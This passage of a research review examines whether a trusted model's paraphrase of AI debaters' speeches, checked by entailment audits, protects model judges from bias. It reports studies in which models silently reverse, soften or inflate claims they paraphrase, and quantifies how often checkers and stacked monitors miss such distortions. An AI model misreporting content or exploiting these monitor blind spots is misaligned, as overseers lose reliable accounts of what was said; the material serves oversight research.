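The preference for formatting is therefore not a reason to use audited paraphrase, because a script can remove markdown with little effort. Audited paraphrase should be compared with showing judges only the original text, with its markdown already removed. Otherwise the measured benefit of paraphrasing would include the benefit of removing the formatting.

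Asking judges to reason step by step before deciding also reduced their preference for markdown. On a scale from 0 (no preference) to 1 (always choosing markdown), Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.68 to 0.49. Soumik tried the same instruction on 200 comparisons from LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer has some superficial appeal. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 74% to 87%, while GPT-4o and the Gemini and Llama judges gained at most four points. All five judges are from 2025 or earlier, and many newer models already reason before answering, so the instruction may help them less.

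### Content and form in legal arguments

Neither of these experiments had an opponent who argued for the other answer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) comes closer to a debate. It used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the real judges had disagreed. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments for the two sides. In each trial, a model judge read the facts, the legal issue and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and named the winner.

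Each advocate appeared on either side at random. If a judge paid no attention to the arguments, every advocate should therefore win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measured how far the results departed from that:

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of wins for two advocates over n trials. A value of 0 means an even split and 0.5 means that one advocate always won. All 20 judges tested favoured some advocates over others, counting different reasoning settings of the same model as separate judges. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and more than 90% of the time, depending on the judge.

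To test whether weak advocates lost because of the content or the form of their arguments, Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case. If weak advocates lost because they had missed good points, the summary should have narrowed the gap. The gap narrowed slightly for 14 of the 20 judges, but no single change was statistically significant. Suttle and Lillis then had two of the advocates, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, each argue against itself, with only one side given the summary. The side with the summary won more often in all eight combinations of advocate and judge. Only one of these differences was significant on its own, but a result this consistent would be unlikely by chance if the combinations were independent.

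Better legal points helped a little, but most of the gap between advocates came from something else. Part of that gap may remain after a faithful paraphrase, because an advocate with the same list of points can still choose better ones, tie them more closely to the facts or answer an obvious objection. Suttle and Lillis have published their data, so someone could rewrite the 1,200 arguments in one neutral style and see how much of the stronger advocates' lead remained. That would measure how style affects who wins, but not how it affects accuracy, because these cases have no agreed right answer.

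Suttle and Lillis also compared one-sided with two-sided persuasion. Each judge first decided a case from the facts alone, then decided it again after a single argument for the opposite result was added. GPT-5-nano, at its lowest reasoning setting, changed its verdict in 82% of these trials. But when it was given arguments for both sides, it was one of the judges least affected by the quality of the advocate. Suttle and Lillis suspect that it couldn't tell the stronger argument from the weaker one and was deciding more or less at random. Swapping the order of the two sides changed its verdict 58% of the time.

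This weakens any direct inference from Cai and colleagues' results to debates. A judge that accepts every one-sided explanation may be confused, rather than swayed, when it is given one for each side. Rewriting both arguments in plainer prose might help such a judge by making them easier to read, but only a test with real debates would show that benefit.

The order of the two sides affected good judges too. Swapping them changed 11% of verdicts from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the steadiest judge, and between 14% and 38% of verdicts from most of the others. Running a judge twice, once in each order, at least shows which verdicts depend on the order.

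### Judges that favour their own writing

The experiments that rewrote text before judging studied self-preference, the tendency of a model judge to favour its own answers. This could matter in a debate if one debater is the same model as the judge or a closely related model. If both debaters are copies of one model, neither should gain from it. The experiments are still useful because they measured how a judge's choices changed after the text was rewritten.

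Self-preference is hard to measure, because a judge may prefer its own answers simply because they are better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, describe the chance that a judge picks its own answer as σ(δ + b). Here δ is the real difference in quality, b is the judge's bias, and σ is a function that turns scores into probabilities. They define self-preference as the average of

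σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)

which is how much more often the judge picks its own answers than an unbiased judge would. To estimate the second term, they combined the verdicts of three other models. This reference agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 comparisons.

The correction can reverse a conclusion about bias. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama-3.1-70B, while Llama rated the two equal. The reference judges gave Qwen's answers 54.5%, so by that standard Qwen slightly underrated its own answers, although a comparison with Llama's ratings alone would suggest that it favored them.

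Chen and colleagues tested rewriting by having a separate model, DeepSeek-V3, put both competitors' answers into the same style. This reduced Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference from 18.7% to 7.2% and Llama-3.1-70B's from 3.3% to 1.4%, a drop of about 60% in each case. They report that the rewriting changed the content very little. Both Llama models were base models, whereas a debate judge would normally have had the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

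Chen and colleagues asked for "attractive" rather than neutral prose in this test, and self-preference still fell. Perhaps this was because both answers sounded alike, not because they sounded plain. A uniform style takes away the cues that a judge could use to recognise its own writing. It would not necessarily make the judge less open to jargon or extra claims, which can persuade no matter who wrote them.

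### When more rewriting made things worse

Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that thorough rewriting can backfire. Pairs of models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and gave their reasons. One model in each pair then judged which answer was right, with access to the passage. Mahbub and Feng kept only the pairs with exactly one right answer, and only the verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the answers. They focused on harmful self-preference, in which a judge picks its own wrong answer over the other model's right one.

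In those cases, judges tended to favour the answers they identified as their own (a correlation of 0.63). To disguise the judge's answer, Mahbub and Feng had another model replace two of its words with synonyms. After this change, when its own answer was wrong, Mistral Small picked the rival's right answer 33.5% of the time, up from 26.8%. Kimi-K2, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.5-Air each improved by about three percentage points. Thirty annotators compared 500 answers before and after the change, and their choices showed no difference in quality.

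Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the difference in style altogether by having the judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers would read like the judge's own work. Both harmful self-preference and the judge's ability to identify its own answer increased. They attribute this to shared belief, because even without the stylistic cues the judge could still identify the answer that matched its beliefs, and it judged that answer to be both correct and its own.

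Style still mattered, however. In a further test, Mahbub and Feng had the judge write the reasons for the rival's answer and the rival write the reasons for the judge's. The three stronger judges became more willing to choose the rival's correct answer when they had written the reasons for it. The weaker judges did not, and became less accurate.

The increase may also have occurred because the judge weakened an argument while paraphrasing it. The judge had already got the question wrong, and the argument supported the answer it had rejected. Human annotators established only that the synonym changes were harmless, which doesn't rule this out. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, had an outside model do the rewriting and treated both answers alike. Their questions were also open-ended requests for help, where a judge has less reason to believe that one answer is false. Any of these differences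 could explain why uniform style helped in one experiment and hurt in the other.

In a debate, it is safer to have a trusted model other than the judge rewrite both sides' arguments. These precautions don't help when the judge shares a debater's mistaken belief, because the judge will tend to agree with that debater however the argument is worded. Only better evidence from the opponent can correct this.

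Some of what Mahbub and Feng count as harmful self-preference may be ordinary error. They look at questions the judge has already answered wrongly, and a judge that misunderstood a passage would often choose the wrong answer whoever wrote it. A fairer baseline would be how often the judge chooses the same wrong answer when another model wrote it. Mahbub and Feng acknowledge that removing the bias completely would mean separating the judge's verdicts from its beliefs about what is correct, which nobody would want in a judge.

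Mahbub and Feng also repeated the test with computer code, where it is much easier to check whether rewriting has kept the meaning. Another model restyled the judge's own program, and they ran both versions on the available test cases. They discarded the roughly 2% of rewritten programs that behaved differently. When Llama-3.3-70B was the judge and had written a faulty program while GPT-4o had written a correct one, restyling raised the judge's accuracy from 39% to 50%. With Llama-3.1-70B as judge, accuracy on the same comparison stayed at 37%. The samples were small, but the check on meaning was about as good as such a check can be. A debate speech has no test cases to run, so an auditor would have to judge from the text alone whether the paraphrase makes the same claims with the same certainty.

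## Lost hedges and inflated certainty when language models paraphrase

Language models often change how certain a claim sounds, even when asked only to paraphrase one sentence. *From 'May' to 'Is'* gives the most detailed measurements. In it, Belem, Wu and colleagues had five models rewrite 397 findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. Depending on the model, plain paraphrasing changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the scientific findings and 24% to 38% of the X-ray sentences. These rates include many slight changes and some that people would dispute, so they are less damaging to the case for audited paraphrase than they look.

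### Measuring a change in certainty

Belem and colleagues write c(x) for the certainty that a text x expresses, from 0 to 1. For an original x₀ and its rewriting x₁, the change is

δ = c(x₁) − c(x₀)

A positive δ means the rewrite inflated the claim, and a negative δ means it toned the claim down. The distortion rate is the share of rewrites with a nonzero δ.

They couldn't measure c directly from a sentence, so they estimated the direction of the change by comparing the two texts. They gave GPT-5.4-mini the original and the rewriting, labelled only "Text A" and "Text B", and asked which stated its main finding more confidently. The model could answer that one was clearly or slightly more confident, or that there was no clear difference. They ran each comparison twice, once in each order, and counted the pair as unchanged if the two answers pointed in opposite directions.

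To check this measure, 129 people compared the certainty of texts from a set of 240 pairs. They agreed only weakly (a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-5.4-mini's answers had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the average human answer, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual's. The measure is therefore about as good as a person at a task on which people often disagree. In a pilot with 100 pairs written to be equally certain, an earlier version of the measure reported a difference in 13, so part of the measured distortion is probably noise.

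| Model | Scientific findings changed | Same, by an older classifier | X-ray sentences changed | Same, by an older classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 26.4% | 25.8% | 7.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 31.2% | 29.1% | 13.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 36.0% | 24.3% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 24.7% | 31.1% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 33.2% | 38.3% | 13.0% |

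The older classifier scores each text separately instead of comparing the two. It gives lower rates, but it misses many cases where a fairly confident sentence becomes a very confident one, so the true rates may lie in between.

The threshold for counting a change matters even more. Belem and colleagues also had the models rewrite the scientific findings as sentences for *The New York Times*, which changed the certainty in 44% to 75% of cases. When they counted only the rewrites that GPT-5.4-mini rated clearly more or less confident, the figure was 4.3% to 15.6%. Some changes in the plain paraphrases would matter in a debate. Gemini changed "may be" to "is" in a finding that happiness after a birth may be strongest the first time. Claude turned a conclusion that vitamin D and exercise "would have" positive effects into a report that they had significantly reduced abdominal fat.

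The instructions may have caused some of the distortion. The prompt for paraphrasing scientific findings included an instruction to avoid copying phrases from the original. A model following it has to replace "may", and few alternatives mean exactly the same thing. The prompt for X-ray sentences had no such instruction, which could explain part of the lower distortion rate there. A neutral paraphrase only needs to remove the debater's rhetoric, so the trusted model could copy every hedge exactly.

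### Inflation is more common, but not in every model

On the scientific findings, Claude, Gemini and Qwen raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, averaged over paraphrases and news rewrites. GPT-5.4-nano and Llama raised and lowered it about equally often. On the X-ray sentences, every model except Llama raised certainty more often than it lowered it.

Whether a paraphrase inflates or tones down a claim depends heavily on how certain the original sounds. Belem and colleagues ranked the scientific findings by certainty and compared the bottom quarter with the top quarter. All the models except GPT-5.4-nano inflated 50% to 75% of the least certain findings and toned down 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. Some of this is unavoidable, because a sentence that already sounds certain has little room to sound more so. Even so, paraphrasing tends to bring hedged and confident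 claims closer together.

Shortening explains only part of the inflation. Dropping hedges saves words, and shorter rewrites did inflate certainty more often, but several models also inflated certainty in about half of their news rewrites that were within one word of the original's length. Journalistic habits don't fully explain the inflation either. By the same measure, human-written news reports of these findings differed in certainty from the papers in 23.9% of cases, though the journalists did not have the same instructions.

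### Larger models, whole documents and repeated paraphrasing

Using a larger model does not reliably reduce these errors. In news rewriting, Claude's distortion rate fell from 74.8% for Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% for Opus 4.7, but GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than its smallest version, at 46.1% against 44.3%. In paraphrases of X-ray sentences, Opus 4.7 was barely better than Haiku. The direction of error also varied with the kind of text. GPT-5.4 toned down about twice as many scientific findings as it inflated, but when it changed an X-ray sentence, it nearly always inflated it. Anyone choosing a trusted model would therefore have to measure its errors on the kind of text it will rewrite. Stronger models have come out since, but operators may well choose a smaller or older trusted model if they find those easier to trust.

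Whole documents are more like debate speeches than single sentences are. When the five original models paraphrased or summarised 500 academic abstracts, the certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the claims they kept. These changes were much more lopsided, with inflated certainty 3 to 11 times as common as toning down. In whole X-ray reports, the certainty changed in only 2% to 5% of sentences. Nobody has checked the document-level measure against human readers, and a one-sentence summary has much less room for hedges than a full paraphrase.

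At a rate of 15% to 25%, a debate with 90 claims would contain roughly 14 to 22 changes in certainty. If one in five of them is clear enough to matter, which is a guess loosely based on the news rewrites, and the audit catches 70% of those, as in the earlier invented example, about one would remain per debate. That is just under that example's break-even point of 1.5, but well over the 0.4 that followed from the detective debates. The next section examines what checkers actually catch.

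Repeated paraphrasing can inflate certainty further. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times and compared every version with the original. With scientific findings, most of the distortion came in the first pass. With X-ray sentences, certainty kept rising, and the share of sentences that Claude Haiku 4.5 inflated grew from 20% after one pass to 40% after five. One sentence said that there "could be" small amounts of fluid around the lungs, then that they "may be present", and finally that they "are present". The X-ray reports contained about three times as many hedges per 100 words as the scientific findings, so there were more hedges for paraphrasing to remove.

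This matters in a debate if a failed audit sends the speech back for another attempt. The trusted model should start again from the debater's own words, not from its rejected paraphrase. The same problem arises when debaters read only paraphrases of each other's speeches, because any point a debater repeats from its opponent's last speech will be paraphrased a second time.

### Asking a model to preserve certainty

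Belem and colleagues added three instructions to the prompt, one after another: preserve the meaning, do not hallucinate, and preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, average distortion in paraphrases of scientific findings fell from 50.6% to 40.1%. The last instruction did the most to balance the direction of the errors, and about half of the remaining changes inflated certainty. But in a debate, each claim must be paraphrased accurately, because a trusted model that strengthens one debater's claim and weakens the other's is unfair to one of them even if its errors balance on average.

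Asking a model to be accurate can make it generalize more. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts to find conclusions that had become broader, for example when a result about the people in one trial became a statement about patients in general. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, compared with just asking for a summary.

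Findings about temperature also conflict. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad conclusions at temperature 0, where a model always chooses the most likely next word. Belem and colleagues found that the same setting increased certainty distortion by 9% to 20%. The two studies covered different errors in different tasks, so both results may be correct, but a designer can't assume that a setting chosen from either study will protect hedges in debate speeches.

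Changing how the original states its uncertainty may work better. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, had models compress short notes for storage, as AI agents do when they save memories. Each of 60 claims appeared once with its uncertainty in brackets and once with the same uncertainty in a labelled field. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the uncertainty 30% of the time when it was labelled and 14% when it was in brackets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept it 56% and 41% of the time. Making the bracketed remark longer did not help. These tests were much harsher than paraphrasing, because the models had to fit eight notes into at most 25 words.

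A debate could also require debaters to label the certainty of each main claim. A script could then copy the labels unchanged, bypassing the trusted model. A bluffing debater could label everything "certain", but the opponent could attack that as a separate claim.

### Edits that were supposed to fix only the grammar

A trusted model can damage an argument even when its task is narrower than paraphrasing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White et al., 2026) used 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, each with expert feedback. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revised the essays under five instructions, including one to revise for grammar.

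One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. When Claude edited the grammar, it wrote that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits and that America is not ready. Claude dropped "perhaps" and reversed the reason, which now supports the opposite conclusion. In a debate, an opponent could win the point by quoting the student's sentence.

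Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that even grammar edits significantly change an essay's meaning, but this result depends heavily on the feedback given to the models. They measured the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Without the feedback, grammar edits moved the essays by only 0.010 to 0.013 on one such measure. With it, the shifts for Gemini and GPT-5-mini were about three times as large. The feedback included advice on claims, evidence and reasoning, which gave the models some reason to change more than the grammar. The "minimal" instruction also produced large shifts, but it told the models to rewrite the essay at a similar length.

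A small distance between embeddings doesn't prove that an edit is harmless, though. Belem and colleagues built pairs of sentences that differed only in certainty, and most pairs had nearly identical embeddings, so dropping a "perhaps" would hardly change the distance.

When Abdulhai and colleagues asked for a general revision, the models used 37% to 54% more positive words and 24% to 38% more negative ones. They also cut pronouns by 40% to 60%, which made the essays less personal. Removing "I" can remove the source of a claim, as when "I counted twelve buses" becomes "twelve buses ran". The researchers hadn't asked for neutral prose, so a trusted model with better instructions might avoid the emotional words, but a neutral paraphrase is partly meant to make prose more impersonal.

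In a trial from the same work, 100 people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with access to a model. The share of essays that took no side was 69% higher among people who relied heavily on the model than among people who wrote alone. The model wrote much of the text in the heavy users' essays, so the result is weaker evidence about paraphrasing.

### How distortion could favour one debater

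If the trusted model inflates every claim in a debate by the same amount, both cases would look stronger to a judge comparing them, but the difference between them would stay the same. If the inflation adds i₁ to one side and i₂ to the other, the comparison changes only by i₁ − i₂. Shared inflation could therefore leave m, the number of uncaught distortions, high while keeping h, the chance that each one spoils the verdict, low. It would still mislead a judge who also has to report how strong the evidence is, or who is deciding whether either side has proved its case.

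But even a trusted model that treats both debaters alike may hurt one more than the other, because they start from different wording. In the bus-lane debate, suppose the honest debater has only six weeks of data and says that the lane "may have cut" the journey by four minutes. The opponent is bluffing and says that the lane "had no effect". The trusted model changes "may have cut" to "cut" and leaves the bluff as it is. The opponent then correctly points out that six weeks of data can't establish a four-minute saving, and the honest debater appears to the judge to have overclaimed. The paraphrase has also removed the difference in tone that might have shown the judge which debater was being careful.

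No debate experiment has tested this, and there are reasons to doubt it would happen often. Paraphrasing may also make the bluffer sound less certain, since most of the models toned down 20% to 50% of the most confident scientific findings. If the honest debater has another turn, it could reply that it never claimed to be sure, which would help as long as the judge believes it.

Losing a hedge might even help the honest debater if the judge is a model that penalises caution. In examples from *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B graded answers to job interview questions and gave a score of 1 to a candidate who would "try to" take feedback constructively and see it as a chance to grow. Its stated reason was a lack of detail, so the hedge may not have been the cause. Still, a judge like this might prefer "cut" to "may have cut", in which case removing the hedge would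 offset some of its bias.

There is better evidence for a different one-sided error, in which a model misreports claims it would judge false. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for one central claim, which matched what models generally accept in one version and contradicted it in the other. The models were asked only to summarise the documents, but all of them were less faithful to the claims they would reject, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. They softened "confirmed" to "claims", added words such as "falsely", refused the task or reported the opposite of what the document said.

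Refusals would do little harm in a debate, because operators would notice them and could show the judge the original speech. Refusals account for much of the problem in Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the largest gap. On safety topics such as health misinformation and social bias, it refused 46.6% of the time and silently reversed the claim in only 1.3% of cases. One version of the open model Tulu 3 silently reversed 46.9%. With 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation, silent reversals almost disappeared and softening became the main error. Debate speeches may fall between those posts and the formal documents.

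Zahraei and colleagues found almost no gap on contested political, moral and scientific questions. When they asked for a one-sentence answer instead of a summary, the gap for open models averaged 30.6 points on safety topics, 9.5 on facts and mathematics, and 0.5 on contested questions. Debate is meant for hard questions, on which the trusted model may have no firm view, but the model may still be confident about some of the many smaller claims in a debate.

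This error would consistently favour whichever debater the trusted model agrees with, unlike inflation on both sides. If the model is right, the paraphrase helps the correct side, but then it would be simpler to ask the model for the answer. If the model is wrong, the paraphrase weakens the honest debater's most surprising claims, which the judge most needs to read accurately.

Belem and colleagues looked for a similar effect but found almost no relationship between the direction of distortion and whether the model agreed with the claim. However, they used real research findings, few of which would flatly contradict what a model has learned, whereas Zahraei and colleagues wrote their claims to contradict it. A trusted model might therefore paraphrase most of a debate without favoring either side and still misreport the few claims that flatly contradict what it has learned.

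Telling the model to be faithful is again unreliable. In Zahraei and colleagues' tests, it improved faithfulness by a median of 8.8 points but made five of the fifteen models less faithful. Retraining one model to prefer faithful summaries of claims it would reject worked better, cutting its gap from 21.6 points to 10.7. An easier precaution would be to have two trusted models with different leanings paraphrase the same speech and send any disagreement to a person. That would not help with claims that both models wrongly reject.

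## How well entailment checks catch unfaithful text

No instruction reliably stops a trusted model from turning "may have cut" into "cut", so audited paraphrase depends on checks that catch the change afterwards. LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark that combines 11 datasets, gives a fair idea of how well such checks work. Each item has a source document, a claim, and a human label for whether the document supports the claim. The test set contains 29,320 claims, many from summaries and long answers that language models wrote. Annotators labeled 78% of the claims as supported.

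The benchmark covers the half of a fidelity audit that checks whether a paraphrase adds anything to the debate speech, with the speech as the document and each statement in the paraphrase as a claim. To check whether the paraphrase leaves anything out, the same checker can take the paraphrase as the document and each statement in the speech as a claim.

### How a checker reaches a verdict

LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* describes two general approaches, one of which uses a small model trained for entailment or a similar task. The model reads the document and the claim together and returns a probability that the document supports the claim. The claim passes if the probability is above a threshold, usually 0.5. MiniCheck 7B, a well-known checker of this kind, was trained on about 14,000 deliberately difficult inference problems and 21,000 synthetic examples.

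The other approach is to ask a general language model whether the document supports the claim. The model doesn't have to explain its answer. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) told two open models to reply only "Yes" or "No". They then took the probabilities each model gave to the two words and rescaled them to add up to 1. Jev, the commercial decision system from the complaints study, works in a similar way. It takes a yes-or-no question about a text and returns a probability, and it cannot generate text.

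Raising a checker's threshold for accepting a claim catches more unsupported claims but rejects more supported ones. LLM-AggreFact therefore uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it catches. A checker that accepted everything would score 50%. The benchmark averages the scores from its 11 datasets equally, so the largest dataset, with 16,371 claims, counts as much as the smallest, with 358.

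### Scores in November 2026

The best systems reach about 79.5%. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports 79.51% for one that combines three checkers. Hobbs and Hinson founded Genstrata, which sells GauntletScore, and they keep its code and the identity of its checkers secret. But they have published its verdict on every claim, so anyone can recalculate the score.

When Deußer and colleagues last checked the public leaderboard, on 15 November 2026, a model called nimble-v4-max had the highest average, 79.45%. The next four systems scored between 78.5% and 79.0%, including Jev at 78.7%. In their own test, Jev scored 78.6%, and the small open model Gemma-4-E4B was only three points behind at 75.6%.

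GauntletScore splits each claim into parts and checks them with two fast commercial decision models, Readers A and B. Unless both confidently classify the claim as supported, it also uses Reader C, a slower general-purpose model. A fixed rule combines the results and counts evidence against a claim only if two readers agree on it.

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
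|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 89.1% | 66.6% | 77.9% |
| Reader B | 88.4% | 66.3% | 77.3% |
| Reader C (sample of 2,992 claims) | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| GauntletScore | 81.9% | 77.2% | 79.5% |

The combination beat the two fast readers by 1.7 and 2.2 points. On the sample that Reader C also judged, it led Reader C by 0.4 points (95% interval −0.7 to 1.4), so it may be no more accurate than Reader C alone. About half of its lead over the fast readers comes from one dataset of news summaries, AggreFact-CNN, which has only 57 unsupported claims.

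These averages also hide large differences between kinds of text. Reader A caught 84% of the unsupported claims in one dataset but only 37% of those in AggreFact-CNN, where a summary of several sentences often has one wrong detail. An audit that checked a whole paraphrased speech at once would face the same problem, which is a good reason to check it claim by claim.

### Nine distorted claims out of ninety

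Suppose the trusted model distorts 9 of the 90 claims in a debate, and the audit uses one checker that accepts 89% of faithful claims and catches 67% of distorted ones. The checker catches about 6 of the 9 distorted claims and misses 3. It also rejects 11% of the 81 faithful claims, or about 9, so most of the 15 claims it rejects are faithful.

Three missed distortions per debate is more than either of the earlier break-even estimates, 1.5 and 0.4. Rewriting the rejected claims would add another 0.5 on average if the trusted model distorts a tenth of its 15 rewrites and the checker misses a third of those distortions.

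Adding a second checker would catch more distortions but also raise more false alarms. If either checker can reject a claim and their errors are independent, a distortion survives only when both miss it, which happens 0.33 × 0.33 = 11% of the time. But a faithful claim has to pass both, and only 0.89 × 0.89 = 79% do, so false alarms rise to about 17.

A fidelity audit has to test in both directions, which also raises false alarms to about 17 if the errors are independent. Each direction catches a different kind of mistake, so testing both doesn't give the audit a second chance to catch the same one.

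### Why a second checker adds less than it should

Entailment checkers tend to fail on the same claims. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 entailment problems, each labeled by 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 problems; if their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On a second set of problems, the best model beat the vote by 6.5 points.

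Kohli summarises the overlap as an effective number of independent judges,

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and φ = 0.39, n_eff is about 2.2. Two judges with the same correlation are worth about 1.4.

Some of this overlap may come from the problems themselves. People also disagreed about many of them, and several models can reasonably differ from a majority label that is debatable. Kohli adjusted for how much people disagreed and found that this explained little of the shortfall. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Using different models therefore reduces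 the overlap, but much of it remains.

The same correlation can be put into the debate example. If each checker misses a distortion with probability p, both miss it with probability

p² + φp(1 − p)

With p = 0.33 and φ = 0.39, both checkers miss about 20% of unfaithful texts, compared with 11% if they were independent. Their false alarms also overlap, so there are fewer in total than with independent checkers. These results are rough because Kohli's figure combines misses with false alarms and comes from a different task.

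| Audit | Missed, of 9 distorted claims | False alarms, of 81 faithful claims | Missed, of 36 distorted claims | False alarms, of 54 faithful claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fast checker | 3.0 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 5.9 |
| Two, with independent errors | 1.0 | 16.8 | 3.9 | 11.2 |
| Two, with φ = 0.39 | 1.8 | 13.7 | 7.0 | 9.2 |
| GauntletScore's rates | 2.1 | 14.7 | 8.2 | 9.8 |
| Reader C's rates | 1.8 | 16.4 | 7.4 | 11.0 |

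In the last three rows, two fast checkers with shared errors, a commercial system with three readers, and a single strict model would all miss about 2 distortions in 9 and raise 14 to 16 false alarms. Much of the benefit of a second layer comes from extra strictness, and an operator could get some of that by raising the threshold on one checker.

The columns for 36 distorted claims assume a distortion rate of 40%. That is about how often models changed the certainty of claims when paraphrasing scientific text, even when prompted to preserve it. Many of those changes were slight, so this is a pessimistic case. One checker would miss about 12 distortions, and a fifth of the claims it accepted would be distorted. Adding a second checker whose errors overlap with the first's would cut the misses to 7. If the trusted model were better and distorted only 9 claims, a single checker would miss only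 3, so improving the paraphrase helps more than adding checkers.

### A paraphrase is supposed to lose something

As the bus speech showed, a successful neutral paraphrase will fail a strict two-way entailment test. To pass, a paraphrase of that speech would have had to keep the detail about the nurses in the rain and change only the wording around it.

The usual solution is to list the claims that the paraphrase must preserve and check whether it entails each one. This audit only catches the loss of claims on the list. If the trusted model writes the list, any claim it mistakes for decoration will be missing from both the list and the paraphrase, and no checker will detect the omission. If the debater writes the list, it will probably include persuasive details that aren't evidence, such as the nurses. Limiting the number of listed claims would force debaters to choose between such details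 and evidence, but would also hurt a debater with a complicated case.

General rules about what a rewrite must preserve don't transfer easily to debates. The instructions that Zahraei and colleagues wrote for judging summaries require the main claim to keep its "epistemic strength intact" but allow a summary to leave out the number of researchers, their institutions and their methods. Those omissions are sensible in a summary, but a debate about whether to believe a study may be entirely about its methods.

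An audit must also decide how to treat additions. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, labelled 2,044 sentences from model-written summaries and found that about 9% were supported only with outside knowledge. One article said that the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963, and the summary said that he had won the Masters Tournament. The summary is correct because Masters winners receive a green jacket, but a reader who doesn't know that could not confirm it from the article. A trusted model that explains specialist references to a lay judge would make such additions on purpose. The audit could reject them all, which would make the paraphrase less useful, or let the checker rely on its own knowledge, which would let any mistakes in that knowledge into the debate.

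Strict checking wrongly rejects even some ordinary paraphrases. On WiCE, a dataset of claims from Wikipedia and the sources they cite, GauntletScore accepted only 71% of the supported claims, while Reader A accepted 88%. Hobbs and Hinson had AI agents review a sample of the errors, and most of GauntletScore's own mistakes came from rejecting a fair paraphrase or rejecting a claim over a trivial missing detail.

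### Do fact checks notice a missing "may"?

A perfect entailment check would catch the hedge missing from the bus paraphrase. But real checkers learn from human labels, and people may label a paraphrase like this as faithful if its facts look right. LLM-AggreFact reports scores by dataset rather than by type of error, so a score of 79% is of little use for estimating how many missing hedges a checker would catch.

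Measures of overall similarity are a poor substitute for entailment checks. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, the similarity between originals and rewrites stayed high even after five rounds of rewriting, although the certainty expressed in the text changed.

It is probably better to ask about certainty separately. A checklist in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has six questions about certainty, including whether a summary leaves out words like "may" or "suggests" and whether it turns a hypothesis into an established fact. Belem and colleagues' method of asking a model which of two texts is more certain could also serve as a check, but the model sometimes reversed its answer when the order of the texts was swapped, and a stronger model could not resolve roughly a third of those cases.

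A simple script could look for hedges that appear in the original but not in the paraphrase. It would be useful as a second check because its errors would differ from a language model's. But "may have cut" can become "possibly cut" without changing the meaning, so the script would need a good list of equivalent hedges. Crude rules can also reject faithful text. When GauntletScore's rule for comparing numbers decided the verdict, it caught 29 unsupported claims but wrongly rejected 107 supported ones.

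### How far to trust the human labels

All these catch rates assume that the labels are right. In *Averaging Bias* (August 2026), Zhang, Feng and Zhou tested whether people follow the usual rule that one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. They had five open models judge every sentence, then combined the verdicts using the minimum, which fails a summary if any sentence fails, and the mean, which gives credit for the sentences that pass. If people applied the rule, their labels should have matched the minimum better than the mean.

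The labels matched the mean better for all five models in two of the four collections, and for three of the five in the other two. People seem to accept a summary that is mostly right.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models had flagged at least one sentence. Two of the collections came from LLM-AggreFact. Such summaries made up 2% of those labelled faithful in AggreFact-CNN and 40% in a mixture of multi-sentence texts from LLM-AggreFact's other datasets. A person then reviewed a sample of the flagged sentences and confirmed errors in 10 of 13 from AggreFact-CNN and 22 of 28 from the mixture. Some of the errors were overstatements, which are the most important kind for an audit to catch.

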